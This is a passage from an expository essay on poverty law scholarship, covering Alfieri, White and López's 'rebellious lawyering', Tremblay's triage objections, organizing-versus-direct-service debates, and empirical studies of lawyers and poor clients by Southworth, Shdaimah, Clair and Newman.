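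As Mansfield summarizes Alfieri's argument, a client arrives with a story full of meanings and images from her own social world. The lawyer interprets it through categories he already has, and believes he is being neutral. He keeps the parts that fit and drops the rest. He then presents the result as her story, although it portrays her as dependent and inferior, and nobody hears the version she told. Alfieri describes this as a kind of violence that lawyers commit by interpretation.

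Suppose a roofer with a ruined back applies for disability benefits. He tells his lawyer that he can't climb a ladder, that he looks after his two grandchildren every afternoon, and that he is proud his daughter can rely on him. The lawyer writes that he is in constant pain and can do almost nothing. She leaves out the grandchildren because an official might conclude that a man who can look after small children can hold a job. Her account may be accurate, but the roofer would hardly recognize himself in it.

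White's experience shows why a lawyer might write this way. She had advised disabled clients to describe themselves as completely helpless because they had to meet the legal definition of disability. In his 1992 work on poverty lawyers' use of stories, Christopher Gilkerson distinguishes the stories that clients and lawyers tell from general narratives within the law, which assign characteristics to people according to their social position. If benefits go only to people who seem helpless, a lawyer has to make her client seem helpless to win. Alfieri is right that this can humiliate the client, but a change in the lawyer's attitude would not remove the requirement.

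His remedy was for lawyers to include clients' narratives in the stories they tell on clients' behalf. In a companion article he went further and urged them to replace the lawyer's narrative with the client's. He and like-minded writers also wanted clients to have more control over their cases. The roofer's lawyer, for example, might let him talk about his grandchildren at the hearing and then ask what an afternoon with them does to his back. That could be more convincing than a list of things he can't do.

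It could also lose him his benefits. Mansfield mentions a criminal case in which a client of the law teacher Clark Cunningham cross-examined a witness himself, and Cunningham saw "some higher risk of conviction." Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much the client cares about being heard. Neither the traditional lawyer nor Alfieri can know that without asking. Alfieri wrote that Mrs. Celeste had retained him to tell her story, but legal aid practitioners later objected that most clients want a result. Mrs. G. seems to have wanted both, since she kept telling White that she had never meant to do anything wrong, even after the county dropped its claim.

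### López and lay lawyering

White and Alfieri focused mainly on what happens to a client's words once a lawyer becomes involved, while Gerald López was more interested in how people deal with trouble before they meet a lawyer. He grew up in a mostly Mexican neighborhood of East Los Angeles, where activist lawyers began to arrive in the 1960s. According to Harvard Magazine's *“Rebellious Lawyering” author Gerald López*, he remembered them as energetic, well-meaning and strikingly ineffective. They didn't know the neighborhood and were reluctant to immerse themselves in it, so they tended "to fit our needs and aspirations into pre-established frameworks."

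As a law student at Harvard in the early 1970s, López worked in a clinic that Gary Bellow supervised. The clinic assigned him to the public defender's office, which sent notes telling teenagers facing minor charges to come in for a meeting. Most didn't come, and some also missed their court dates. López and another student started knocking on doors instead, in white neighborhoods where people had warned them not to go. He recalls that every family welcomed them, seeing that the students were going out of their way for the children. A lawyer who stayed in the office might have concluded that these clients didn't care about their cases.

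The title of López's 1984 article, "Lay Lawyering," captures the idea on which he built his later work. He saw lawyering as a form of problem-solving, which people without law degrees do all the time. A woman who wants to persuade her landlord to wait a week for the rent has to work out what he is worried about, what he will believe, and whether the neighbor he trusts would speak up for her. A lawyer who argues before a judge does much the same thing in a more stylized way, with special rules and vocabulary.

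If this is right, a poor client brings skill and local knowledge to the lawyer's office as well as facts and preferences. Mrs. G. knew how to read the officials in her town, and the idea of telling both stories was hers. López hoped that people who learned to recognize and extend such know-how would gain confidence in handling situations that had seemed completely foreign, with or without a lawyer. This gives Wexler's rule a stronger basis. Clients should do more for themselves both because they can be taught and because they are already good at part of the job.

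However, the theory uses the word "lawyering" very broadly. Talking a landlord into waiting doesn't teach a tenant to recognize an invalid eviction notice. The argument works best for the parts of a legal problem that resemble everyday life, such as judging what an opponent will accept. It applies much less to deadlines and rules of evidence, where clients have little experience to draw on.

### Regnant and rebellious lawyers

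López developed these ideas in *Rebellious Lawyering: One Chicano's Vision of Progressive Law Practice* (1992). He criticized what he called regnant lawyering, the prevailing idea of how to practice law for people with little power. Ball (1994) explains in *Power from the People* that the regnant lawyer is on the client's side and wants to change the world, but dominates the people she is trying to help.

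The table sets out the main differences, drawing on Ball's account of the book.

| | Regnant lawyer | Rebellious lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Professionals, especially lawyers | Lawyers, clients and other helpers together |
| What clients contribute | A problem for the lawyer to solve | Their own knowledge and ways of coping |
| Main method | Formal representation, preferably in court | Any method that helps, including self-help |
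| Teaching people about law | A marginal activity | A central part of the job |
| Ties to local institutions | Few or none | Part of everyday practice |

López thought even left-wing lawyers condescended to poor people by assuming they couldn't trust the ways poor people already cope. If a tenant was heating her apartment with the oven and splitting the gas bill with her neighbor, a regnant lawyer would see only a safety hazard. A rebellious lawyer would also notice that the two women already cooperate, and might ask who else in the building they can rely on.

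Rebellious lawyers explain the law in terms anyone can use, and they expect their clients to teach them how things work in the neighborhood. They also work with what López calls lay lawyers, people without legal training who know their community well and whom others ask for help. Together they train groups of people to represent themselves and one another in ordinary dealings with landlords or officials. López insists that this training is not a second-best service for people who can't get a lawyer. Nor does he think the poor should simply be left to solve their problems on their own.

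He offers no master plan. Rebellious lawyers in the book work things out unevenly as they go, drawing on experiences and institutions that other lawyers neglect. This makes sense if every community is different, but it makes it hard to tell whether a particular lawyer is following the model. A lawyer who goes to court for a client might be a regnant lawyer acting from habit, or a rebellious one who has talked it over with everybody and decided that court is the best choice.

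### Lucie Fung looks around her office

López explains most of this by following fictional characters through their daily work. One of them, Lucie Fung, has just become executive director of the Community Law Office in Rosario, an invented city near Berkeley, California. She spends her first three weeks watching how the office runs, and López uses her observations to describe a client's visit.

By the time the legal interview begins, a client has already learned something in the waiting room about how much the office respects her. The couches are low and give no support, so an elderly or disabled client may find it painful or embarrassing to get up. The receptionist is preoccupied and brushes off a vulnerable person without meaning to. A lawyer who thinks her job begins with the interview would not be concerned about any of this.

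Fung finds more problems in the lawyers' offices. One lawyer dazzles clients with jargon and unwarranted confidence. Another focuses on technical strategy to avoid the complications of clients' lives. Several keep sloppy files and have had no training in how to respond to clients' everyday crises. These lawyers have chosen to work for poor people and would probably be hurt to hear that they dominate anyone.

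Fung also discovers the work of Helen Padilla, a lawyer whose interviews, files and memos are careful and competent. Padilla wants the office to become more involved in the life of Rosario, especially among low-income women. She has written to her colleagues about her own efforts, but they have not responded. She prepares for her conversations so thoroughly that she practices being herself and plans where to improvise. Ball, who taught the book to law students, worried that this could make lawyers self-conscious and distance them from their clients. López seems to have seen the danger too, since another of his characters fears that so much rehearsal is making him less spontaneous, and a colleague finds that character a little precious.

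López made up the office, drawing on his own experience and observations. The details of the couches and the receptionist are convincing, and they draw attention to things that Binder and Price's three-stage interview leaves out. Readers can recognize places they have worked in, which may help explain why the book influenced so many lawyers. But they can't learn from it how common such offices are, or whether Padilla's clients do better than her colleagues' clients.

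### Where López parts from client-centered counseling

Rebellious and client-centered lawyers both listen carefully, take the client's own knowledge seriously and reject the traditional model. Michelle Jacobs, the critic of the counseling textbooks, argued that clients will take part in decisions as equals only when lawyers practice rebelliously. The Rebellious Lawyering Institute's *What is “Rebellious Lawyering”?*, a collection of mostly admiring passages about López's work, includes her argument. The two approaches still differ in three ways.

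First, López is concerned with the community as well as the individual. A client-centered lawyer asks about the tenant's neighbors if they matter to her decision, but a rebellious lawyer always asks, because the whole building may be without heat and the tenants may be able to help one another after the lawyer has gone. A rebellious lawyer also needs to know the community's history. Jacobs gives the example of Cunningham's work for a client named DuJon Johnson. To practice rebelliously, she wrote, Cunningham and his students would have had to know something about relations between Black and white people in Ypsilanti, Michigan.

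Second, López treats the law as one means among several. Dinerstein's grid starts with the client's goals but still has legal routes down the side. A rebellious lawyer might suggest that the tenants visit the landlord together or ask their church to speak to him, though they might still sue. In a passage in the Institute's collection, Rebecca Sharpless says López believes that working at the grassroots with people who aren't lawyers is more effective than advocacy within the legal system. Stories about invented characters can't show whether he is right. A visit may embarrass a landlord who lives nearby but have no effect on a company in another state.

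Ball thought López's emphasis on problem-solving was too narrow. He argued that a lawyer should sometimes create a problem by turning people's anger into legal or political action, and should sometimes stand by a person whose problem nobody can solve. López later came close to this view. He told Harvard Magazine that he still took cases he was likely to lose, for clients who couldn't pay but wanted to fight, because making an opponent take these clients seriously could change their lives.

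Third, while Binder and Price asked lawyers to be neutral, López's rebellious lawyers openly contribute what they know and think, and expect clients to do the same. When the tenant asks her lawyer what he would do, he can tell her that he would talk to the neighbors before signing anything, and why. She can reply that he doesn't know her neighbors. This is more honest than hiding a preference, and it works well if she feels able to contradict him. López expected people to gain that confidence by working with lawyers on equal terms, but she may not have it yet on the day she first comes in with an eviction notice.

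The lawyer's openness also doesn't settle who decides when tenants in the same building disagree. In the earlier example, the landlord will fix the tenant's heat if she drops out of the joint complaint. She wants to accept, but her neighbors want her to refuse. A client-centered lawyer who represents only her knows the choice is hers. A rebellious lawyer who has helped all the tenants organize has to bring them together to discuss the offer, and if they can't agree, he faces the same kind of division Bell described in Atlanta.

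## Objections to rebellious lawyering and tests of it, 1992 to 2012

Paul Tremblay taught clinical students at Boston College. In 1992, the year López's book came out, he objected to rebellious lawyering on the grounds that a lawyer who spends an evening with a whole building of tenants can't spend it on somebody else's eviction.

### Rationing

In *A Tragic View of Poverty Law Practice*, Tremblay (1992) accepted most of what White, Alfieri and López had written about how lawyers treat poor clients. But he doubted that their remedies would work in an ordinary legal services office, which he compared to a hospital emergency room. More people arrive in crisis than the office can help, so its lawyers practice triage, deciding who gets help and how much.

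Tremblay found his best example in Alfieri's own work. Alfieri regretted planning a lawsuit over food stamp rules without involving his client. He hadn't given her the statutes, regulations and court decisions, or discussed how he meant to use them. But he also mentioned that 30 or 40 people had come to the office for help the same day she did, and only 10 or 12 got past the screening. Tremblay wondered whether a lawyer might run a better practice by teaching his clients less and using the time to represent some of the people he would otherwise turn away. He disliked the idea and thought it needed more work, but he couldn't dismiss it.

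Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer has 1,500 hours a year for eviction cases, and her help raises a tenant's chance of staying from 20 to 40 percent. At ten hours a case, she helps 150 tenants and saves 30 homes. If including each tenant in the legal work raises the time to fifteen hours, she helps 100 tenants and saves 20 homes. She would save 30 again only if the tenants' contributions raised their chance of staying to 50 percent. López thought clients' contributions would often improve their cases, and one of his fictional lawyers expects her client's involvement to produce "a far more effective legal product." López and Tremblay had only stories as evidence for and against this claim.

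If Tremblay is right about triage, it may also explain why legal aid lawyers behave as López's regnant lawyers do. Tremblay noticed that some critics said these lawyers relied too heavily on lawsuits, while others, including Bellow, said they settled too quickly and didn't take clients' claims seriously enough. These complaints seem to conflict, but he suspected that both habits came from how legal services offices work. A lawyer who changed her attitude after reading López would still have just as many clients waiting for help.

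Shauna Marshall, a law teacher sympathetic to López, partly agreed. In a 2000 article excerpted in the Rebellious Lawyering Institute's *Influence of Rebellious Lawyering on Legal Practice and Pedagogy*, she blamed huge caseloads for the quick, routine handling of cases. She added that it is easier to theorize about limiting caseloads than to turn a needy person away. She also blamed lawyers' social distance from their clients and a training that taught them to treat every problem separately. Smaller caseloads would not remove these last two causes, and rationing does not explain why a lawyer does all the talking in a short meeting with a tenant.

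### Present clients and future ones

Rebellious lawyering asks clients to take part in their own cases and to join with others, and these demands can conflict. Tremblay's *Rebellious Lawyering, Regnant Lawyering, and Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1992) calls them the "client voice" and "collectivist" themes. A lawyer who follows the "client voice" theme does what her current client wants, but the "collectivist" theme may require her to spend that client's time, or time she would otherwise have given the client, on changes that will mostly help other people later.

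Suppose a legal services office can either keep five families in their homes this month or spend the same hours building a tenants' association. The association has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, and would prevent thirty evictions over the next few years if it did. On average it prevents six evictions, slightly more than the five individual cases, but four times out of five it prevents none and the five families have lost their homes. Tremblay compared this with a problem in medical ethics, in which people feel bound to rescue a particular patient even if spending the money on prevention would save more lives. Ideally poor people would have the legal equivalent of both emergency rooms and public health planning, but one legal services office has to do both jobs.

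Defenders of rebellious lawyering can reply that what the families lose may not be worth much. A tenant who wins her case still has the same landlord, and Marshall points out that many poor people deal with the same housing authority or welfare office year after year. What a client learns from taking part in one dispute can help her in the next, so any sacrifice she makes is for her own future rather than for strangers. This is a good reply for someone like Mrs. G., who would still depend on the welfare department after her hearing, but it offers little to a tenant who is about to be evicted.

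The choice should then depend heavily on what the client wants, but some of the writers Tremblay discusses gave the client little part in it. Alfieri had written that lawyers should not bring lawsuits for relief without also organizing poor people politically. Tremblay agreed that this followed from Alfieri's premises, but noted that the client had no say in choosing the goals. He expected that many clients in crisis would choose immediate help if asked.

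An office could avoid the problem by accepting only clients who agree to collective work. Tremblay thought it presumably had the right to do this, but he left open whether doing so would be ethical.

### When being heard costs the client

White's and Alfieri's stories were easier to accept because they ended well. Alfieri's client Josephine V. spoke "out of turn" at her welfare hearing, giving an impassioned account of her life that didn't fit her lawyer's plan, and she won. Tremblay counts White's client Mrs. G. as another winner, although she lost at her hearing. He asks what we would say if these clients had spoken in their own way and lost for good.

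White's own account of how officials hear poor people suggests that this could easily happen. López had argued that persuading people means telling them a story they already half believe. A lawyer may therefore improve a client's chances by translating her story into legal terms, even if she no longer recognizes it. Tremblay's answer was that the lawyer should explain the risk to the client and let her choose, as informed consent requires.

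Some clients would rather be heard than win. Clark Cunningham described a prisoner whom a federal court had assigned to his office. The students on the case saw a promising argument that the prison had denied him due process, and wrote their brief around it. But the prisoner believed the whole disciplinary system was unconstitutional. He fired his lawyers because turning his theory into a more conventional one violated his integrity.

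A client-centered lawyer would respect the prisoner's choice and argue the case as the prisoner wanted. But Tremblay suspected that a legal services office would give such a case very low priority and that the prisoner would end up without a lawyer. Client-centered counseling gives a client authority over his case only after the office has decided to take it, so it can't protect him from being turned away.

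Tremblay acknowledged that he might be too pessimistic because he was so entrenched in the existing system. He added that an office could escape triage if it were redesigned to choose cases by community need, perhaps by taking only certain kinds of housing or welfare disputes. However, the more closely its lawyers followed such a plan, the less they could do what individual clients wanted.

### Simon on influence

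William Simon had earlier criticized client-centered counseling for replacing politics with feelings. In 1994, he objected that the new writers on poverty law were so afraid of lawyers dominating clients that they had trouble admitting how much influence a lawyer needs to be useful.

Simon traced this fear of lawyers' domination through three periods. Wexler had wanted lawyers to organize poor people on a large scale and accepted that this would involve some domination. Bellow was more worried about it but thought lawyers could correct it. He proposed bringing many small housing or welfare claims against the same institution, to pressure it and encourage the clients to work together. By the early 1990s, scholars thought even the best-intentioned lawyer might dominate clients, and they often wrote about one lawyer and one client. Hopes for what lawyers could achieve with their clients had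 shrunk as this fear grew.

He connected this with the hostile politicians and unsympathetic courts that legal aid lawyers faced by then. Kessler, in *Lawyers and Social Change in the Postmodern World*, similarly notes that López's book appeared when faith in law as a force for progress had been badly shaken. On this reading, scholars turned their attention to the lawyer's office partly because it was one of the few places where change still seemed possible.

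Organizing requires a lawyer to influence her clients. For example, ten tenants in ten buildings might rent from the same company, which keeps their deposits when they move out. None of them will suggest acting together, because they have never met and only the lawyer has seen all ten files. If she suggests it, she brings in her own idea of what they should do, and her enthusiasm will probably affect their answers. But she is not dominating them as long as each tenant can say no and still get help with his own deposit.

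Ascanio Piomelli defended López against such criticisms in a 2000 article, excerpted in the Rebellious Lawyering Institute's *Influence of Rebellious Lawyering on Law Practice and Pedagogy*. Critics complained that the new scholarship studied only the "microworld" of lawyer and client. Piomelli replied that López places both in a network of family, neighbors, organizers and officials, and wants lawyers to study how large political and economic structures work. López also accepts that lawyers have special skills and should speak their minds.

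The reply is convincing about López but less so about Alfieri. Piomelli himself contrasts the two, saying that Alfieri concentrates on the harm lawyers do to clients' stories. A lawyer who thinks of translation as violence will struggle to do much for the ten tenants, because she must start by deciding that their ten different complaints are the same.

Piomelli conceded that many practicing lawyers read López's portrait of the regnant lawyer as an attack on nearly all of them, and that people rarely change their methods because a professor has called them insensitive. But he thought polite criticism alone might not have got anyone's attention.

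### Help with conditions attached

In the 1990s some lawyers put ideas like López's into practice by combining legal work with community organizing. Cummings and Eagly (2001) examined the results in *A Critical Reflection on Law and Organizing*. Both worked for nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles, Scott Cummings on community development and Ingrid Eagly with immigrant survivors of domestic violence. They thought the approach had won real gains for poor communities but remained largely untested.

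Cummings and Eagly saw a contradiction in what supporters of combining legal work with organizing asked of lawyers. Lawyers were supposed to play a small part because they tend to take over and their knowledge was no better than anyone else's, yet organizers wanted them for that knowledge. At the Workplace Project, which organized immigrant workers, lawyers worked in teams with organizers, and when organizing didn't get results, the project asked the lawyers to sue. Few lawyers had any training in organizing, and experienced organizers might reasonably resent a lawyer who expected to learn it in a few weeks. Cummings and Eagly also thought supporters had exaggerated the weakness of ordinary legal work, since lawsuits had forced many institutions to change.

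Many clients can't organize. Cummings and Eagly mention people with severe disabilities, parents who support a family alone, and undocumented immigrants who risk deportation if officials notice them. A woman escaping a violent husband may put herself in danger by going to a community meeting. People seeking asylum or custody of a child have problems too individual for a group to solve. An office that moved its lawyers into organizing would have less time for all these clients. There were then about 6,000 full-time legal services lawyers for 45 million eligible people, or one for every 7,500.

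Even willing clients have limited time. One Los Angeles lawyer described a group of garment workers who had helped lead the effort to set up the city's first multiethnic workers' center. After they became plaintiffs in a lawsuit, their lawyers met with them on evenings and weekends so that they could participate fully, and the workers began to miss the center's meetings. By doing what Alfieri recommended, the lawyers left the workers less time for politics.

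The most serious charge was that organizing could itself become a form of domination. The Workplace Project gave legal help only to workers who agreed to take part in its organizing. Make the Road by Walking, another community group, required people to join before it provided services such as a lawyer. Cummings and Eagly asked whether such clients wanted to organize or agreed because they had no other way to get a lawyer. They cite two examples from Lucie White of how unwilling participants can feel. Students in a literacy class that also taught politics regarded the politics as outdated propaganda. People in a homeless shelter resented having to attend an empowerment group in return for a bed.

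Andrew Friedman of Make the Road answered that his group told people not to join just to get a lawyer, and referred people uninterested in its mission to lawyers elsewhere. A small group with little money can also fairly argue that it may spend what it has on people who share its aims, and that it no more dominates the people it turns away than a labor union dominates workers it doesn't represent.

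The strength of this answer depends on whether the people the group refers elsewhere can get help there. If another office can take their cases, they can choose between two kinds of help. If the other offices are full, a worker who wants his unpaid wages must either attend the meetings or give up the money. Derrick Bell had put the Leake County parents in a similar position by making desegregation the condition of his help. The same rule may therefore be acceptable at one of several organizations in a large city and oppressive at the only legal aid office in a rural county.

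Some pressure would remain without the condition. Lawyers are usually practiced talkers, and one who leads a discussion can steer it without meaning to. Organizers also have hierarchies. Cummings and Eagly note that white men long dominated one influential school of community organizing, and that only two decades earlier organizers were still debating whether women should be lead organizers. When a lawyer leaves decisions to "the community," the most confident speakers at its meetings may end up making them.

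Cummings and Eagly wanted someone to compare the results of organizing with those of conventional legal work before offices moved lawyers from one to the other, though they didn't want lawyers to give up organizing. They cite a later attempt by Tremblay to weigh four kinds of practice. He found that mobilizing clients might well achieve the most but was "enormously speculative" compared with handling cases.

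### The defense of direct service

Direct service means representing one person with one problem, such as an eviction or a denied benefit. Its defenders objected to the widespread view that it matters less than bringing test cases or building movements. Some thought it had low status partly because people saw it as caring work, which women usually do and others undervalue.

Defenders of direct service start from what clients ask for. Mansfield had already objected to Alfieri that poor people go to lawyers "because they have legal problems." Suppose a dishwasher's employer owes him $900, and he has thought about it and wants the money. A lawyer who tells him that his real problem is the restaurant industry may be right about the industry, but she is replacing his view of what he needs with hers. Bellow had complained that lawyers defined clients' problems too narrowly, but the defenders of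 direct service saw that a lawyer can also override a client by defining his problem too broadly.

This argument doesn't settle how an office should divide its time. Other dishwashers at the same restaurant may be owed money too, and some of them will never find a lawyer. An office that handles only individual claims has also made a choice for its community, even if only out of habit. But an office can't justify organizing by claiming that it gives the dishwasher what he asked for. It has to either say openly that it is putting other people's needs ahead of his, or persuade him that acting with his co-workers is a better way to get his money. Persuading him is more respectful, but it may fail.

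### What Chicago lawyers reported

Most of this debate rested on cases that its participants had handled or invented. In 1993 and 1994, Ann Southworth gathered broader evidence by interviewing 69 Chicago lawyers who did civil rights and poverty work. In work published in 1996, she found that how these lawyers and their clients divided decisions depended on the lawyer's practice setting.

As Cummings and Eagly describe her findings, the clearest contrast is between lawyers who went to court and those who did business work for community groups. A business lawyer might draft a contract for a neighborhood organization building low-cost housing, or negotiate with a bank on its behalf. The group had already decided what to build and needed the lawyer to get it done, so he had much less opportunity to substitute his own goals for the client's than a lawyer who meets a frightened tenant a week before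 her trial.

Tremblay later found something similar in *Rebellious Strains in Transactional Lawyering*: poor people who hire lawyers to help them start small businesses more readily keep control. An entrepreneur comes in with a plan and can usually put off signing a lease while she thinks about her lawyer's advice, whereas a tenant facing eviction has a court date. If the difference is due to what clients bring and how much time they have, domination depends less on the lawyer's character than either Alfieri or the defenders of the traditional model thought.

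Another possible explanation is that lawyers who like taking instructions choose business work, while those with strong views about justice choose litigation. Southworth also relied on what lawyers told her about themselves, and a lawyer less observant than White might honestly have told an interviewer that Mrs. G. had made every decision herself.

Southworth's interviews also showed that lawyers seldom practiced the way López recommended. They had helped with organizing or community education in 20 of the 137 litigation matters they had handled in the previous two years. Southworth found that the lawyers did think strategically about politics, contrary to some critics' descriptions of them as narrow technicians, but most of their work was closer to providing a full range of legal services than to leading a rebellion.

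Scholars later worried less about domination, partly because they had a different kind of client in mind. Cummings (2019) observed that legal writers had come to see social movements as mobilized clients who lead the political struggle themselves, and that this drew attention away from activist lawyers who dominate the groups they serve. A movement that can direct its lawyer is in a position like that of Southworth's neighborhood organizations, but a tenant who comes in alone with an eviction notice is no better protected from domination by her lawyer than she was in 1977.

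### Clients who want the lawyer to take charge

In a study published in 2009, Corey Shdaimah interviewed legal services lawyers and their clients. Some of the clients wanted the lawyer to take charge.

This weakens one kind of evidence for domination. Since Bellow, critics had described meetings in which the lawyer decided and the client went along, and had usually taken her agreement as a sign of weakness. Shdaimah's interviews suggest that some of these clients may have been getting what they wanted, though they don't show how many. Interviews with an office's clients also leave out the people it turned away, and a client who depends on her lawyer may be reluctant to criticize him.

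Other studies support the critics more directly. Tremblay cites Hosticka's 1979 article on lawyer-client interviews as showing that legal services lawyers often failed to be faithful to clients' stories or to put clients' goals ahead of their own. He also cites Austin Sarat's 1990 study of people on welfare, in which clients thought their legal services lawyers did not press their claims with much zeal. Sarat's finding fits surprisingly well with Shdaimah's, since a client who complains that her lawyer isn't fighting hard enough may want him to do more without particularly wanting to do more herself. None of these studies counted how often lawyers decided against a client's wishes, so the charge of domination remains plausible for some offices but unproven in general.

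Shdaimah's clients pose a problem for client-centered and rebellious lawyers, who want clients to be active. Suppose the tenant with the broken heat, who has two jobs and cooks for her mother every night, tells her lawyer to handle it. A lawyer who follows Wexler would like her to call the housing inspector herself, so that she will know how to do it next winter. If he refuses to call because learning will be good for her, he is being paternalistic. If she can't find another lawyer, he is also dominating her, even though he is trying to free her from lawyers. Ellmann had made a related complaint, which Tremblay repeats, that Binder and Price told lawyers to lead clients through a client-centered conversation without asking whether the clients wanted one.

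A rebellious lawyer might answer that the tenant's preference isn't entirely her own. Officials have made decisions for her all her life, and she may not know that she would be good at dealing with the inspector or would enjoy it. Simon argued in an earlier article that lawyers should consider that people can have interests they aren't aware of. Mrs. G. was uneasy when she agreed to her hearing, but cheerful after it. This is a reason for the lawyer to offer to let the tenant make the call, explain what she might get out of it, and perhaps offer again in a month. It doesn't justify making his help depend on her answer, because she may decline only because she is tired.

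To respect her choice, the lawyer also has to find out what she is handing over. "Handle it" could mean that he should make the telephone calls, choose the legal arguments, or accept whatever settlement he thinks is fair. If he knows that she wants to be warm and to stay near her mother, he can do the first two without asking her. When the landlord offers her money to leave, he has to ask, because accepting would give up something she wanted him to protect. If he has never asked what she wants, her instruction gives him almost no guidance, and he will probably do what the office does for everyone.

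She must also be able to change her mind. A businessman who leaves a deal to his lawyer can take it back or hire someone else, so he keeps control of the deal even while he ignores it. The tenant probably can't hire anyone else, so she can take back the decision only if her lawyer lets her and she knows what is happening in time to object. Her lawyer could call her before each step that would be hard to undo, tell her what he plans to do, and ask whether she still wants him to do it. Each call would take about five minutes, which even one of Tremblay's overloaded lawyers might be able to spare.

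## Studies of lawyers and poor clients since 2013

Researchers know more about what happens between lawyers and poor clients than they did when Hosticka wrote in 1979, but they still seldom study their conversations directly. Linda Smith (2018), in *Rx for Teaching Communication Skills*, found only a few systematic studies of real consultations between lawyers and clients, although social scientists had been analyzing doctors' conversations with patients for years. The clearest recent evidence that lawyers override poor clients comes from criminal defense. Bellow criticized offices that handled civil cases, so this evidence doesn't directly show whether those offices have changed.

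### Defendants in Boston

The sociologist Matthew Clair's *Being a Disadvantaged Criminal Defendant* (2020) draws on a study of 63 people accused of crimes in the Boston area and 42 officials, including 14 court-appointed lawyers. Between October 2015 and January 2019, Clair interviewed 52 of the defendants, watched 18 in court or with their lawyers, and interned for a month in a public defender's office. He counted 20 of the defendants as poor, meaning they had neither a four-year degree nor a stable job. Another 32 were working class and 11 were middle class.

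The poor and working-class defendants usually had court-appointed lawyers, and many didn't trust them. They thought these lawyers earned too little to fight hard, had too many cases, and were too friendly with prosecutors. One man, Robert, said public defenders didn't want to fight prosecutors "because they have to eat lunch together later in the day." Basten had raised the same worry about lawyers' lasting relationships with officials.

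Differences in race and class added to the distrust. Racial minorities made up nearly 67 percent of defendants in 2012 but just under 25 percent of staff public defenders in 2016. Having a lawyer of the same race didn't always help. Tim, a poor Black man, was excited at first to get a Black lawyer. But she kept expressing surprise that his record showed only petty offenses, and he decided she thought he was a drug dealer.

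Other defendants had learned to distrust lawyers when they were young. Donna was 14 when police arrested her for possessing marijuana. Her lawyer took notes at their first meeting and, when Donna asked what they said, told her not to worry about it. More than thirty years later, Donna still felt that her lawyers were working for the other side.

Clair classified the lawyer-client relationship in 114 court cases. Poor defendants withdrew from their lawyers in 76 percent of their cases, compared with 8 percent for middle-class defendants. In a little over half of the withdrawal cases, the defendant seemed resigned to whatever happened. In the rest, the defendant learned some law and tried to work around the lawyer.

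Defendants who seemed resigned were not necessarily indifferent. Mary, for example, was quiet at the first hearing Clair watched and missed the second, so her lawyer made decisions without her. She had lost her job, become depressed and started drinking heavily, and on the day of the second hearing she was in the hospital. An observer in the courtroom might have concluded that she didn't care about her case.

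### Clients who learn some law

Defendants learned about the law in prison libraries, from other prisoners and by watching other people's hearings. Don, who was facing heroin charges, noticed that many people who got lighter sentences had given the judge evidence of their addiction. Tonya learned from court hearings and from a woman in her sober house that a psychologist's letter might help her. López wanted lawyers to respect this kind of practical knowledge.

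However, defendants often knew what a legal tool was for without knowing how the court expected people to use it. While in jail, Gregory mailed the judge a motion to suppress evidence, and the judge denied it. Another defendant sent a judge a motion without telling his lawyer, which broke a rule against contacting the judge without the prosecution's knowledge. His lawyer told Clair that such filings made her angry because they called her expertise into question.

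A man called Drew had a more serious conflict with his lawyer. Police had stopped his car and charged him with possessing a gun. He thought the stop was illegal and wanted his public defender, Tom, to file motions to dismiss some charges and exclude evidence. Tom warned him that judges rarely exclude police evidence, and later urged him to accept a plea deal, which would mean far less prison time than losing at trial.

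At a hearing on one of the motions, a police officer failed to appear, and the judge called the lawyers to the bench to discuss it. Drew asked why they had to talk where he couldn't hear. Tom whispered that he would tell him what they discussed, but Drew blurted, "This is my life we're talking about here." He also ignored an order from the bench to remove his hands from his pockets. Tom then stopped representing him because he feared another outburst would disrupt the case. Tom told Clair that Drew's next lawyer was "not very competent."

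Tom may well have been right about the motions and the deal. He gave Drew his reasons, and the Model Rules probably required him to do little more than consult Drew about motions. But Tom could leave when the relationship went bad, which defendants in Drew's position usually can't do. Another defendant, Kevin, tried to fire his lawyer, but the judge wouldn't let him. Tonya wrote to the court from jail to ask for a new lawyer and got no reply.

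Lawyers can also hurt clients by leaving. One man wanted his union's lawyer to file motions, and the lawyer asked the judge for permission to withdraw. The man asked to keep the lawyer because he earned too much to qualify for an appointed one and too little to hire one. The judge let the lawyer withdraw and gave the man 30 days to find another.

Lawyers sometimes have a good reason to keep a client quiet. Clair watched a man try to explain in court that he hadn't resisted arrest, shouting that he couldn't have fought four officers, while his lawyer yelled at him to stop talking. A defendant who talks about the incident may help the prosecutor convict him. Letting clients speak for themselves, as White recommended, can hurt them much more in criminal court than at a welfare hearing.

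### Why middle-class defendants delegated

Middle-class defendants almost always left the legal work to their lawyers. When police caught a young woman called Kema driving under the influence, her father hired a neighbor as her lawyer. The neighbor took care of everything, and Kema never went to court. Cases like hers don't necessarily show that poor defendants would do better if they trusted their lawyers too.

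Clair's evidence doesn't support that conclusion. He suggests that resisting a lawyer might lead to a worse result, but he didn't measure its effect on convictions or sentences. Middle-class defendants also differed from poor ones in money, education and earlier experiences with the police, and they often had private lawyers. Any of these differences could explain both their trust in their lawyers and any good results in their cases. Distrust could also result from bad representation rather than cause it, since a client whose lawyer never has time for him has a good reason to do his own research.

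The 8 percent figure probably represents only about two cases, since there were 11 middle-class defendants and defendants typically discussed two cases each. Clair found some of his defendants through flyers in shelters and sober houses. He wanted a varied group rather than a representative one, so his percentages describe the defendants in his study, not Boston's defendants in general.

One defendant allows a more useful comparison because he had both an appointed and a private lawyer. Arnold, a freelance writer and basketball player, was wary of his appointed lawyer. After a minor-league team drafted him, he hired a private one with his family's money and his agent's connections. He trusted the second lawyer more, partly because he was paying him a lot and partly because the lawyer took the time to explain things. Arnold's education and background hadn't changed, so his greater trust probably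 came from the lawyers themselves or the terms on which they represented him.

Arnold didn't try to direct either lawyer. Like the clients Shdaimah interviewed, he was happy to let a lawyer take charge, but he could replace one he didn't trust.

### What English lawyers said and did

In *Why do some defence lawyers regard their clients as ‘a problem’?* (2017), Daniel Newman describes a year he spent with criminal legal aid lawyers at three firms in one English city. He interviewed them and shadowed them at work.

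In the interviews, every lawyer claimed to be devoted to what clients wanted and needed. They talked about standing up for the vulnerable and fighting for the underdog. At work, they were pleasant to clients' faces, but every one at some point called a client something like "stupid" or a "moron." They all also pushed clients to plead guilty, in many cases when the client said he was innocent and wanted to fight the charge.

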